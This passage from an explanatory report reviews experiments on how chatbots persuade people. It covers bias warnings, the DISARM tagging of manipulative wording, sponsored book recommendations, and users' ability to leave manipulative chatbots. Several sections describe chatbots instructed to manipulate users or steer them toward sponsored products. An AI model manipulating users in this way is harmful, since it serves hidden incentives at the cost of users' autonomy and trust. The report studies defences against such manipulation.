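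Such mistakes could lead people to reject good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. They instructed it to change people's minds while remaining truthful. Some people first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the party they opposed, so Democrats and Republicans got opposite warnings about the same chatbot. The stronger version of the warning cut the change in people's beliefs by 28%, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who read it argued more with ChatGPT, which would be desirable with a manipulator, but here it mostly kept them from accepting a correction.

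DISARM also lowered people's opinion of other chatbots. After the researchers revealed the truth to everyone, people with DISARM agreed less than before that AI assistants generally have their users' best interests in mind (4.18 out of 7, down from 4.61), while the others' agreement hardly changed. This distrust may be sensible, but protection does not have to bring it, since Orchinik and Rand's general paragraph reduced persuasion without significantly reducing trust in AI.

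### Why this worked when warnings on ads did not

The popups on personality-matched political ads removed only about a fifth of the ads' small advantage, while DISARM removed most of a much larger effect. No experiment has compared the two, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

What the warnings told people may explain part of the difference. The popup said that an ad's style suited the reader, which is not obviously a reason to think worse of the ad. DISARM told users that the chatbot was serving a harmful incentive and pointed out the words it was using to do so. Chatbot users who see a tag can also ask for evidence or for the other side, whereas someone reading an ad can only close it. Some of the matching ads' advantage may also have come from ordinary political agreement, which there was no reason to expect a warning to remove.

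The e-book experiment suggests that disclosure during a conversation is not enough to protect people. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for one about twice as large.

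People choosing a book may not have minded being steered toward a sponsored one. After the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points, from roughly a third. The offer was close to asking people what they would endorse on reflection, and most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, although a dollar is a weak test.

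Alternatively, a warning may help people keep an opinion more than it helps them form one. People in the political experiments already had a view, and could keep it by discounting the chatbot's arguments. The people choosing a book had no favourite and depended on the chatbot to find one, so distrusting it left them with no alternative. If so, a warning would help B less, because a "scarcity" tag would give B a reason to be wary of the banner but wouldn't help B decide which shoes to buy.

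### Whether people should stay

Smith and colleagues worry that DISARM could become a "protective honeypot": people might see the tags, feel protected, and keep talking to a chatbot they ought to leave. Warnings also tend to lose their effect as people get used to them, and the experiment lasted only one session. It could not show whether anyone would have left, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

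In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people could stop after two exchanges. Those who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen nothing (3.4 against 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation. This is some evidence that exposing a manipulator does not drive people away, though they may have stayed to argue, and paid participants have little reason to leave early.

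Smith and colleagues recommend that such an interface offer a way out as well as an explanation, for example by suggesting another assistant or a non-AI source. They also want the chatbot to drop its aim when a user objects, so that people don't have to defend themselves in every message. A company could build that into its product if the manipulation were an accident of training, but if the company had chosen the aim, the user would have to leave. B could do that by closing a browser tab, but leaving would be much harder for someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot every night for a year.
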